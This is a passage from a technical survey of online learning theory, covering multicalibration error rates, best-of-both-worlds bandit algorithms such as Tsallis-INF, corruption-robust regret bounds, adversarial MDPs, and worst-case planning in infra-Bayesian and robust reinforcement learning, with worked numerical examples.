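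Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. If a forecast divides probability among ten outcomes in steps of 0.1, it can take 92,378 values, and full calibration requires checking each one. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, instead choose tests to suit the forecasts' users. For each user and each action, the forecasts must be right on average over the rounds when that user takes that action. With five users who have four actions each, this requires only 20 tests.

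By the same reasoning as for Perdomo and Recht's tests, no user could then have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another. The guarantee holds for all the users at once, even against an adversary. For d outcomes, E tests and T rounds, the average error on the n rounds that a test covers is at most about

ln(d × E × T) / √n

With ten outcomes, 20 tests and ten million rounds, this is about 0.02 for a test that covers a million rounds, leaving out constants.

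### The best rates online

Online, the forecaster randomizes between forecasts, and an adversary picks each outcome without seeing the result. The multicalibration error is the largest value over all groups g of

sum, over forecast values v, of |sum, over rounds with forecast v, of g × (forecast − outcome)|

Here g is 1 when the round belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Membership can depend on both the forecast and the context. Some algorithms for this problem use defensive forecasting.

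For decades, the best known bound on ordinary calibration error over T rounds grew as T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains where this rate comes from. Suppose the forecaster knew each outcome's true probability and rounded it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to T/m. Each value is also used on about T/m rounds, and the total outcome on those rounds differs from its expected value by about √(T/m) due to chance. Over all m values, this adds √(m × T). For a million rounds, choosing m = 100 makes both errors about 10,000, which is T^(2/3).

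A forecaster can do slightly better by departing from the true probabilities so that some errors cancel. Dagan and colleagues proved this in 2025, without giving an explicit exponent. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that also beats T^(2/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gives the first explicit exponent, about 0.66294. Ignoring constants, this lowers the error bound for a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500.

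The proof uses a game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus there. Before doing so, the second player may erase minuses to the left of the cell and pluses to its right. The signs represent errors that haven't cancelled, so a strategy that leaves few signs gives a forecaster with low calibration error.

Multicalibration does not allow this improvement in general. In the lower-bound construction of *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, the context reveals the true probability, and there are three groups: rounds when the forecast is clearly too high, rounds when it is clearly too low, and the rest. Forecasts that differ from the true probability cause errors in the first two groups, and accurate forecasts still accumulate error in the third because outcomes are random. The error must therefore grow at least as fast as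 T^(2/3), which matches the best algorithms up to logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Exponent of T in the best upper bound | Exponent in the best lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.66294 | 0.54389 |
| Multicalibration, with a fixed number of groups that depend only on context | 0.66294 | 0.54389 |
| Multicalibration in general | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Smooth calibration | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Omniprediction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

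With a fixed number of groups that depend only on the context, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of memberships, so three groups need at most eight algorithms. If the number of groups grows with T, even as slowly as a power of log T, the general rate can apply.

Smooth calibration uses only tests that vary gradually with the forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (November 2026) settled its rate. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, 2025) found an omniprediction algorithm whose regret is almost as low as the best possible for a single loss function. A forecaster that only needs to support good decisions can therefore learn faster than one that must be multicalibrated.

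### Average errors and constraints on the environment

Multicalibration and incomplete models both deal with only some features of the outcomes, but an incomplete model constrains what the environment can do after each history, while multicalibration constrains the predictor's average errors. A forecaster can achieve multicalibration on any sequence. Suppose it rains on the first 500 days of a record and on none of the next 500. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on this record, even though the model "every day has a 50% chance of rain" is false.

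A multicalibrated forecaster can learn a true incomplete model if it is given suitable groups. For the copied bits, one group can contain every round whose bit copies a 1. Every outcome in this group is 1, so the amounts by which the forecasts fall short of 1 add up to the group's calibration error. At the general rate, this error is about 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 a round. The specialist bound is much stronger and limits the total loss on those rounds to 4.6 with 100 specialists.

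Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. They consider every way the true probabilities could depend on the forecast, consistent with the tests the forecast has passed, and choose the decision rule with the best worst case. The tests define a set of possible realities, much as an incomplete model does.

For example, suppose a forecaster says 0.2 on half of the rounds and 0.8 on the rest, and the only test it has passed is that its average forecast is correct. On each round, a decision-maker bets on 1 or on 0 and earns 1 if the bet is right. Following the forecasts could earn nothing, because the true probabilities might be 1 when the forecast is 0.2 and 0 when it is 0.8. Always betting on 1 guarantees an average of 0.5, the maximin value. If the forecasts are also correct on average over the rounds when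 following them means betting on 1, the true probabilities must be 0.2 and 0.8, and following the forecasts guarantees an average of 0.8.

Kiyani and colleagues prove this in general. Once the forecasts are right on average for each action they recommend, acting as if they were true is the maximin rule, and further tests don't change that. When the forecasts have passed only weaker tests, the maximin rule can differ from trusting the forecasts. In experiments on two datasets, it did better than trusting them when the data changed in ways the tests allowed, and only slightly worse when the data didn't change.

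### What passing the tests leaves open

A predictor can pass every test in a class and still be wrong about every individual. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, half of the people are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0, but no efficient program can tell which are which. Predicting 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test. These tests can't distinguish random outcomes from outcomes that are determined but too complex to predict.

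Two calibrated predictors can also disagree about the same case. Gopalan and Hu note that one might give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%. Each forecast is an average over a different set of days, so both averages can be correct.

The guarantee also depends on the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that if the only recorded attribute is membership in a disadvantaged group, multicalibration can't protect the qualified members of that group. It also doesn't correct for past discrimination that lowered people's incomes and so their true chances of repaying a loan. If the lender later records more about each applicant, new groups become identifiable, and a predictor that passed all the earlier tests may fail the new ones. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm can then continue from the existing predictor. The squared-error argument still applies, so the total number of corrections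 is limited however many times the lender adds information.

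## Algorithms for environments that may be random or adversarial

A guarantee that holds against every adversary is often much weaker than what a learner could achieve in a random environment, and the type of environment is usually unknown. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm performs nearly as well in each type as a method designed for that type alone, without requiring this information.

### Two kinds of bandit

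In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions (or "arms") and sees only that action's loss. In a stochastic bandit, each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, and the gap Δᵢ is action i's average loss minus the best action's. In an adversarial bandit, the environment can choose any losses from 0 to 1 on every round and can base them on the learner's earlier actions. In both cases, the learner is compared with the fixed action that has the lowest expected total loss.

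Leaving out constants, the best achievable regret after T rounds is

stochastic: sum, over all worse actions i, of ln T / Δᵢ

adversarial: √(K × T)

Suppose there are 10 actions and nine are each 0.1 worse than the best. After a million rounds, the stochastic rate gives a regret of about 1,243 and the adversarial rate about 3,162. After 100 million rounds, the figures are about 1,658 and 31,623.

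The standard algorithm for stochastic bandits, UCB1, adds a margin to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, point out that UCB1's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, in an adversarial bandit. UCB1 doesn't randomize, so an adversary can predict its next action and give that action a loss of 1 and all others a loss of 0. With two actions, UCB1 then loses 1,000 over 1,000 rounds, while one of the two actions would have lost at most 500. Exp3 works against adversaries, but its original version tries random actions at a fixed rate, so its regret grows as √T even in a stochastic bandit.

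### Testing whether the environment looks random

Bubeck and Slivkins asked whether one algorithm could nearly match both rates, and answered with an algorithm called SAO. With two actions, a simplified version has three phases:

1. Pick between the actions at random until one looks clearly better.
2. Mostly take that action, but keep testing the other with a probability that shrinks over time. After every round, check whether the results still look random.
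3. If a check fails, switch permanently to a version of Exp3.

If the first phase lasts τ rounds, the learner tests the other action on round t with probability τ/(2t). For τ = 10,000, this probability has fallen to 0.5% by the millionth round, and the learner has made about 23,000 tests. The tests must be rare enough that the learner loses little reward if the action is worse, but frequent enough to detect whether an adversary has since improved it.

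One check tests whether the preferred action still leads by about the same amount. Another compares the plain average of each action's observed rewards with an estimate of its average reward that corrects for how often the learner tried the action at different times. In a random environment, the two should nearly agree. If an adversary changes an action's rewards after the first phase, they diverge, because the plain average gives more weight to periods when the learner took the action more often. For an action the learner now rarely takes, those periods are the early rounds.

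SAO's bounds exceed the ideal rates by logarithmic factors. In the example with 10 actions and a million rounds, these factors multiply the adversarial rate by about 118. Bubeck and Slivkins called their solution only a theoretical proof of concept.

### How Tsallis-INF chooses actions

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the extra factors with a simpler algorithm that never tests whether the environment is random. It works as follows:

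1. Set each action's estimated total loss Lᵢ to 0.
2. On round t, find the probabilities pᵢ that minimize the expression below.
3. Pick an action with these probabilities and observe its loss.
4. Divide the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action, and add the result to that action's total. Leave the other totals unchanged, then go back to step 2.

The expression in step 2 is

(sum of pᵢ × Lᵢ) − 2√t × (sum of √pᵢ)

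The first part favors actions with low estimated losses. The second part is the regularizer, which stops the learner from committing too quickly. It comes from a quantity called Tsallis entropy, with power 1/2, and favors spreading the probability evenly. The minimum is at

pᵢ = t / (Lᵢ − x)²

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions, and on round 100 their estimated totals are 40 and 50. The algorithm takes them with probabilities of about 78% and 22%. If the totals are 4,000 and 5,000 on round 10,000, the probabilities are about 99.2% and 0.8%.

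In a stochastic bandit, the probability that the learner takes a worse action in round t falls roughly as 1/(Δ²t), where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. Each time the learner takes it, it loses Δ on average, so the total regret over T rounds is about ln T / Δ, which is the optimal rate. With less exploration, the learner would be too likely to settle on the wrong action. Other powers of Tsallis entropy also give known algorithms, such as exponential weights for power 1, but they produce the right amount of exploration only if the learner adjusts the regularizer to the gaps, which it doesn't know.

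Step 4 uses the same kind of estimate as Exp4, which is correct on average but noisy. If the learner takes an action that had probability 0.1 and its loss is 0.8, the action's total rises by 8. Zimmert and Seldin also analyze a less noisy version, which subtracts 0.5 from the loss before dividing by the probability and then adds it back. In the example, the total rises by 3.5 when the learner takes the action and by 0.5 when it takes another. The average is still 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. When an action's probability is very small, this version uses the original estimate.

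### Why one algorithm achieves both rates

Both rates follow from a bound that holds against any adversary. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

regret ≤ sum, over all rounds t and actions i, of 2 × √(pᵢ / t)

On each round, the sum of √pᵢ is at most √K, which it reaches when all the probabilities are equal. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The regret is therefore at most about 4√(KT), which is the adversarial rate.

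In a stochastic bandit, we also know that

regret = sum, over all rounds t and actions i, of Δᵢ × pᵢ

The regret equals twice itself minus itself. Zimmert and Seldin apply the first bound to the doubled regret, in a refined form that leaves out the best action, and subtract the second expression:

regret ≤ sum, over all rounds t and worse actions i, of (4 × √(pᵢ / t) − Δᵢ × pᵢ)

Whatever the probabilities are, each term is at most 4 / (Δᵢ × t). Since the sum of 1/t is about ln T, each worse action adds at most about 4 ln T / Δᵢ to the regret. This is called a self-bounding argument. The square-root term can be large only if a worse action keeps a substantial probability, but then the subtracted term outweighs it.

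With all the constants included, the bounds in the example are about 12,650 for an adversarial bandit and 6,130 for a stochastic one. After 100 million rounds, they rise to about 126,500 and 7,800. The proof of the stochastic bound assumes that only one action is best, although Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that this assumption isn't necessary.

The argument uses the gaps but not the average losses, so the averages may change as long as the gaps stay the same. For example, one route to work might always be five minutes faster than another, even though both are slower on some days. In experiments with such environments, UCB1's regret sometimes grew almost in proportion to T, while Tsallis-INF's grew only logarithmically. Thompson sampling failed in the same way as UCB1. This Bayesian method draws a hypothesis from its posterior and takes the best action under that hypothesis. In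 stochastic bandits with average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling.

*Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) presents an algorithm that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule but constructs a new belief every round instead of starting from a fixed prior. In the paper's experiments, it matched Thompson sampling in random environments and did much better than Exp3 in adversarial ones.

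Best-of-both-worlds guarantees also exist for learners with expert advice. Eldowa and colleagues show that Exp4's regret grows as (ln T)² if the losses are random, and only slightly faster than √T otherwise.

Stronger goals can be incompatible. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang that an algorithm with the optimal stochastic rate cannot also have the optimal adversarial rate with high probability. Such an algorithm also can't have the optimal expected regret against an adversary who adapts to the learner's actions, when regret is measured against the action that turned out best instead of the one with the lowest expected loss.

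### Random losses with some corruption

Many environments are mostly random but include some interference, such as fake clicks on an advertisement. The corruption C measures this interference by adding up the largest change to any action's loss on each round. If an adversary changes the losses on 1,000 rounds, C is at most 1,000.

Let R be the ideal stochastic regret, which is about 1,243 in the example. Leaving out constants, Tsallis-INF's regret is then at most

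R + √(R × C)

For C = 1,000, this is about 2,358. An earlier bound, R + K × C, gives 11,243. The adversarial bound still applies, so even heavy corruption can't raise the regret beyond the order of √(KT).

The square root comes from the self-bounding argument. Corruption can make the regret lower than the sum of Δᵢ × pᵢ by at most 2C. If we subtract a fraction λ of the second expression instead of all of it, the gaps contribute about 4R/λ to the bound and the corruption contributes 2λC. For large C, the best choice of λ makes these two contributions equal, so each is proportional to √(R × C).

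This regret is measured on the corrupted losses. The original losses may matter more, for example if the fake clicks distort the learner's data but bring no revenue. Regret on the original losses can be higher by up to 2C.

Corruption does less harm when the learner sees every action's loss, as in prediction with expert advice. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) proves that the regret of known algorithms for N experts is at most about

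ln N / Δ + √(C × ln N / Δ)

and that this is the best possible up to a constant factor. With 10 experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, it is about 175, however many rounds there are.

### Adversarial losses in tasks with several steps

In reinforcement learning, an adversary might change the losses, the transitions between states, or both. If the transitions are fixed, a policy always has the same probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action there. Its expected loss is the sum of the losses, each weighted by the corresponding probability, so the learner can choose among policies much as it would choose among actions in a bandit problem.

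If the transitions are unknown, the learner keeps a set of all those that fit its data reasonably well. To estimate the loss of an action in a given state, it divides the observed loss by the highest probability of reaching that state and taking that action under any transitions in the set. This tends to make the estimates too low for parts of the task where it has little data, which encourages it to explore them.

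*Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives the best rates so far for policy optimization, which adjusts the policy directly instead of optimizing all the probabilities together. (An MDP is a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) For T episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, its regret against the best fixed policy, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, is

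known transitions: √(H × S × (H + A) × T)

unknown transitions: H × S × √(A × T)

With 10 steps, 20 states, 10 actions and a million episodes, these bounds are about 0.06 and 0.63 per episode, and the loss in an episode can be as high as 10. The first rate matches the lower bound when H is no larger than about A. The second matches the best earlier result, which required optimizing all the probabilities together.

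Losses can also fall between random and adversarial. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) considers random, corrupted and fully adversarial losses. It measures corruption by adding up the largest change at each step, so the total can be as high as H × T.

### Corrupted and adversarial transitions

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, allow the transitions to change as well. They compare each episode's transitions with a single fixed set, take the largest difference at each step, and add up these differences over all episodes. If the total is C, the regret grows as

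√T + C

leaving out other factors, even if the losses are fully adversarial and the learner doesn't know C. Completely changing the transitions at one step adds 2 to C, so if this happens in 500 out of a million episodes, C is 1,000.

The benchmark is the best fixed policy for the episodes that actually occurred. Earlier work instead used the best policy for the uncorrupted environment, and with that benchmark regret must also grow with the corruption of the losses. Jin and colleagues also give a best-of-both-worlds version, which replaces √T with a logarithmic term if the losses are random, but it must be given C.

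If the transitions can change completely in every episode, regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode, as in the combination lock. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that this happens only because the learner doesn't see what the transitions would have been after other actions. If it learns all the transitions after each episode, it can run Hedge with one expert for each policy. There are exponentially many policies, but the regret depends only on the logarithm of their number. This method takes exponential time, but the paper cites a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve similar regret, under a standard assumption about computational hardness.

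Their main result concerns environments in which only m fixed steps have adversarial transitions. One example is a network with a compromised router. An attacker can change where the router sends each packet, so the chance that a packet reaches a particular computer varies from episode to episode. But once the packet has left the router for a given neighbor, the rest of its route follows stable probabilities. The algorithm learns these probabilities separately for each possible outcome of the adversarial steps:

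probability of reaching a state = sum, over outcomes c, of (stable part for c) × (probability that the adversary allows c)

Only the second factor changes between episodes. The main term in the regret bound is

H × S^m × √(S × A^(m+1) × T)

so it grows exponentially with the number of adversarial steps but not with the total number of steps. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the full bound for one adversarial step is about 3,300 × √T, leaving out constants and logarithms. If every step is adversarial, the best possible rate is about 100 million × √T. Here the benchmark includes policies that remember what happened earlier in the episode, which can help when transitions are adversarial.

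If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possibility and use Exp3 to choose among them. This adds a term that grows as T^(2/3). Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this rate is the best possible.

### The amount of disorder and its location

A corruption bound depends on the total amount of irregularity in the environment, while an incomplete model specifies which features are regular and which are free. In the example of the compromised router, if the attacker redirects packets in every episode, C grows in proportion to T, and Jin and colleagues' bound becomes useless even though the rest of the network is regular. An incomplete model can leave the router's behavior free and still describe everything else. Appel and Kosoy make a similar objection to bounds that grow with the distance between the environment and the learner's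 models. Such bounds usually require a model to be approximately right in every state, but realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions.

Schlisselberg and colleagues' setting is much closer to an incomplete model because it separates the regular steps from the adversarial ones. But their benchmark is still the best policy in hindsight, so their bound grows exponentially with m. Appel and Kosoy's bound has no exponential factor because its benchmark is the maximin value.

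Stochastic bandits are a special case of Kosoy's framework in which each hypothesis gives every action a fixed average reward and permits any reward distribution with that average. The maximin value is the best action's average reward, so regret against the true hypothesis is the ordinary stochastic regret. Kosoy and Pathak use this to show that regret in their own problem must grow at least as fast as √T.

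Classical adversarial bandits don't fit in the same way. A model that permits any rewards from 0 to 1 is vacuous and has a maximin value of 0, so every learner has zero regret against it, even if the learner's regret against the best fixed action in hindsight is large. With infinitely many actions, as in the traffic-light example, adversarial methods need the rewards to vary regularly with the action, whereas Kosoy only needs the set of possible outcomes to vary regularly.

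Tsallis-INF can sometimes achieve its faster rate when the environment is only partly regular. Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.6, while an adversary sets action B's probability of paying 1 anywhere from 0 to 0.4 on each round. B is always worse by at least 0.2, which is enough for the self-bounding argument. Over a million rounds, the rate is about ln T / 0.2 ≈ 69, compared with √(2T) ≈ 1,414 for an unrestricted adversary. If B's range is instead 0.4 to 0.8, neither action is always better, and the argument no longer applies. Kosoy's algorithm for imprecise bandits can also achieve logarithmic regret when there is a suitable gap, including in some repeated games where the bound for Exp3 grows as √T.

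Kosoy and Pathak mention another way to restrict an adversary, by making it spread out its choices. For example, it might have to pick each input at random from at least a tenth of the possible range. The distributions that meet this condition form a credal set, and the restriction makes prediction as easy as learning from random examples. In that line of work, however, the learner knows the credal set from the start, and its benchmark is the best hypothesis in hindsight.

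## Whether worst-case treatment makes an agent too pessimistic

An agent that uses incomplete models plans for the worst environment each model permits. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes such an agent as assuming that a malevolent deity called Murphy controls the environment and wants to maximize the agent's lifetime loss. But most of what an agent can't model, such as weather and traffic, isn't directed against it. A participant in the forum discussion *Is Infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning* objects that unmodelled factors act more like noise. They make an agent's results worse than full understanding would, but they sometimes help the agent and sometimes hurt it.

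An agent that plans for the worst can give up a lot of reward. Suppose a new crop earns 10 in an ordinary season and loses 1 in a very bad one, while an empty field earns 0. A farmer who can't assign a probability to a very bad season, and who maximizes the lower expectation, leaves the field empty every year, even if the last hundred seasons were all ordinary. Doing nothing often has the most predictable results, so worst-case planning can favor inaction.

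Some environments contain real opponents. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an AI system that manages investments while other traders study its past behavior and try to profit at its expense. Usually, though, the opponent is a metaphor. Kosoy compares it to the adversary in "semirandom" models of computation, which has limited control over otherwise random problems and mainly stands for features of the data that are hard to model. This explains why the mathematics includes an adversary, but planning against one leaves the farmer's field empty whether or not the adversary is real.

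### Guarantees in a friendly environment

Appel and Kosoy's main reply is that an agent with low regret against every model on its list also does well when the environment is not hostile. Let V(M) be the maximin value of model M, and suppose the agent's regret over T rounds is at most R against every model. Regret against M is the shortfall in the worst environment that M permits. If M is true, the real environment is one of those, so the shortfall there is no larger:

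T × V(M) − expected total reward ≤ R

Dividing by T gives

expected average reward ≥ V(M) − R/T

This holds for every true model at once, including the one with the highest maximin value:

expected average reward ≥ (highest V(M) among the true models) − R/T

If R grows more slowly than T, the last term shrinks to zero. The agent's long-run average is then at least the best guarantee from any true model.

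Adding sharper models can only improve this guarantee, apart from the effect on R. A model is sharper than another if its credal sets lie inside the other's, and the minimum over a subset can't be lower. For example, the farmer could add the model "a very bad season has a probability of at most 5%". Under this model, the lower expectation of planting is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45. If the model is true, a farmer with low regret against it will plant in most years.

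A longer list of hypotheses makes R larger, but sometimes only slightly. In Appel and Kosoy's market, with a 1% allowance for error, the limit on a true model's total squared distance from the forecasts rises from 5.3 with one model to 12.2 with a thousand. Choosing actions can be much harder than forecasting. In Kosoy's example with unit vectors, where each hypothesis sets only a lower limit on the reward, the agent might need millions of trials.

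The reply also depends on which hypotheses the agent has. The forum participant who described unmodelled factors as noise suggested that Murphy is constrained by laws we don't yet know and may never know. An agent can't include those laws as hypotheses. If its only true hypothesis is the vacuous one, it is guaranteed only the lowest possible reward.

### A guessing game

Suppose an agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails on every round, and the agent earns 1 if the choices match. The opponent shows heads 70% of the time, whatever the agent does. How much the agent earns depends on its method:

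| Method | What it guarantees on average | What it earns against this opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis, guess at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Heads at least 65% of the time", always guess heads | 0.65 if the hypothesis is true | 0.7 |
| Compete with the best fixed guess | Almost as much as the best fixed guess | Approaches 0.7 |

With no hypothesis, the agent's best worst-case strategy is to guess at random, provided the opponent can't predict the guesses. The hypothesis raises the guarantee to 0.65. This is only a lower limit, and the agent actually earns 0.7.

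The third method needs no hypothesis about the opponent. The agent sees the opponent's choice after each round, so it knows what either guess would have earned and can run Hedge with one expert for each guess. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret against the better guess is at most about 59, so it earns at least 0.694 a round on average. Against a hostile opponent, it still earns about 0.5 a round, because one of the two fixed guesses must match in at least half of the rounds.

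A critic of worst-case planning can conclude that random guessing loses 0.2 per round and that an agent can avoid this loss without hypotheses. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms also take advantage of random environments without any description of them.

A defender can reply that the agent does equally well with a longer list of hypotheses, such as "heads at least 51%", "heads at least 52%" and so on up to 100%, with the same for tails. The best true guarantee among these 100 models is 0.7. The defender can add that Hedge works well here because there are only two guesses and the opponent doesn't react to them. The best fixed action is a harder benchmark to match when there are infinitely many actions, as with the traffic lights, and it can be a poor benchmark when the opponent reacts, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

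Even in this game, the best fixed guess can be a weak benchmark. If the opponent favors heads on odd rounds and tails on even rounds, each 70% of the time, either fixed guess earns an average of 0.5 per round. An agent with a model that describes the alternation can guarantee an average of 0.7. Hedge can match this only if its list of experts includes one that alternates, so both approaches depend on a suitable list of models or experts.

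### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. On each round, the agent follows the candidate policy with the highest lower expectation under its current beliefs, then updates those beliefs from the result. When it had only hypotheses to average with prior weights, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four simple bandit problems.

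They then tested it on the two options described earlier, which pay 1 with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and between 0.4 and 0.8. Regret here is how much less the agent earns than it would from the better option in the actual environment. The agent always takes the second option, so its expected regret is at most 0.3 a round, reached when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favors the first option can have an expected regret of 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also take the second option, so the experiment shows the danger of a bad prior more than a general weakness of Bayesian agents.

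The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to the first option, however high that option's rewards are. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an unknown mechanism could make the first option look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent relies on it. However, an agent using Tsallis-INF could protect itself against this while giving up much less reward. Over a million rounds with two options, its regret against the best fixed option is at most about 5,700, or 0.006 a round. The second option's average reward is always at least 0.4, so Tsallis-INF averages at least about 0.394 a round even against a deceptive mechanism. If the first option's average reward really is 0.7, Tsallis-INF averages at least about 0.694, while Aryal and colleagues' agent might average only 0.4.

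The agent refuses to switch because it was given only one hypothesis, which no observation can narrow. If its list also included the hypothesis "the first option pays at least 0.6", an algorithm with low regret against every hypothesis on the list would have to take advantage of the better payments whenever this one was true.

In a later experiment, the agent does learn. One option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying option is a trap that occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The agent has an ordinary prior over which option pays more, but it leaves open whether the world is safe. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned a probability to the world being risky:

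| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

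These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time the agent takes it. In a safe world, taking the worse option adds 0.4 to the regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to taking it 99 times out of 100. The agent learned which option gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that option would be the trap.

Some caution is reasonable. The higher-reward option gains 0.4 a round in a safe world but loses 9.6 a round on average in a risky one, so it is worth taking only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. An agent with the true hypothesis "the chance of a risky world is at most 1%" would have taken it. The agent in the experiment had no such hypothesis, and it could test whether the world was safe within a single run only by risking a catastrophe.

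All of these problems are tiny, with two options, a few hypotheses and no state that carries over between rounds. Aryal and colleagues say that large hypothesis classes and continuous states remain open problems, and that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The large advantage over Bayesian agents also required a prior of 1% for something that was true 99% of the time.

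### Uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning face the same problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an uncertainty set as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with past data. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst member of this set. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing the size of an uncertainty set. One that is too small may leave out the truth, while one that is too large leads to overly pessimistic decisions, such as building unnecessary power plants or investing so defensively that returns are very low.

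Simplifying assumptions can add further pessimism. Finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so most methods assume that the worst case in one state is independent of the worst case in another. Suppose a drone flies along a straight line and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A wind that slows it on the way out helps it on the way back. If the wind is modeled separately for each leg, the uncertainty set also includes a headwind in both directions, and the drone may carry a larger battery than it could ever need.

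*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) also uses a drone as an example, and points out that the wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy. When several policies are equally good in the worst case, the paper's remedy is to pick a "best-effort" policy from among them. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every permitted environment and better in at least one.

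In one example, an agent starts in a state that gives no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action succeeds with probability x and the other with probability 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, x is 0 and neither action ever succeeds, so purely worst-case planning gives no reason to prefer either. But the second action is better whenever x is above 0. If x is 0.25 and the discount factor is 0.9, the second action gives a total discounted reward of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

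This remedy doesn't reduce the worst-case guarantee, but it only helps when several policies tie for the best one. In Aryal and colleagues' first experiment, always taking the second option is the only policy that guarantees 0.4, so a best-effort agent would never take the first option either.

Another remedy is to change what the agent optimizes. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best policy for the actual environment. In Aryal and colleagues' first experiment, an agent using this criterion would choose at random, taking the first option 37.5% of the time. This would lower its maximum regret from 0.3 to about 0.19 a round, but it would also lower its guaranteed reward from 0.4 to about 0.36.

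A third remedy is to choose the uncertainty set more carefully. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build a set from data so that it contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* notes that the usual methods build the set without regard to the decision it will be used for, so the set may be needlessly large or have an unhelpful shape. The paper proposes learning sets that suit the decision.

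An agent can consider several incomplete models at once, such as a small set of environments and a larger set that contains it. If the small set contains the true environment, an agent with low regret earns about as much as that set guarantees. If only the larger set contains it, the agent can still earn about as much as the larger set guarantees. But the agent may have to act on the small set to find out that it is wrong, which is dangerous if a mistake can be permanent.

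### Pessimism as a safety measure

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent designed to avoid actions with unfamiliar consequences. The agent has a list of complete models. On each round, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

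Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. A familiar action earns 0.6 under all of them. A new action earns 0.9 under three of them, but nothing under the model with weight 0.12. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the new action at 0.79 and takes it. Cohen and Hutter's agent also takes it if β is 0.5, because it then considers only the first model. If β is 0.95, it considers the first three models and takes the familiar action.

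Appel and Kosoy's agent is optimistic when it chooses between models, which leads it to test them. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic when it makes this choice, so it has little reason to explore. Instead, it learns from a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It asks the mentor to choose the action more often when it seems more likely that the mentor could get much more reward than the agent.

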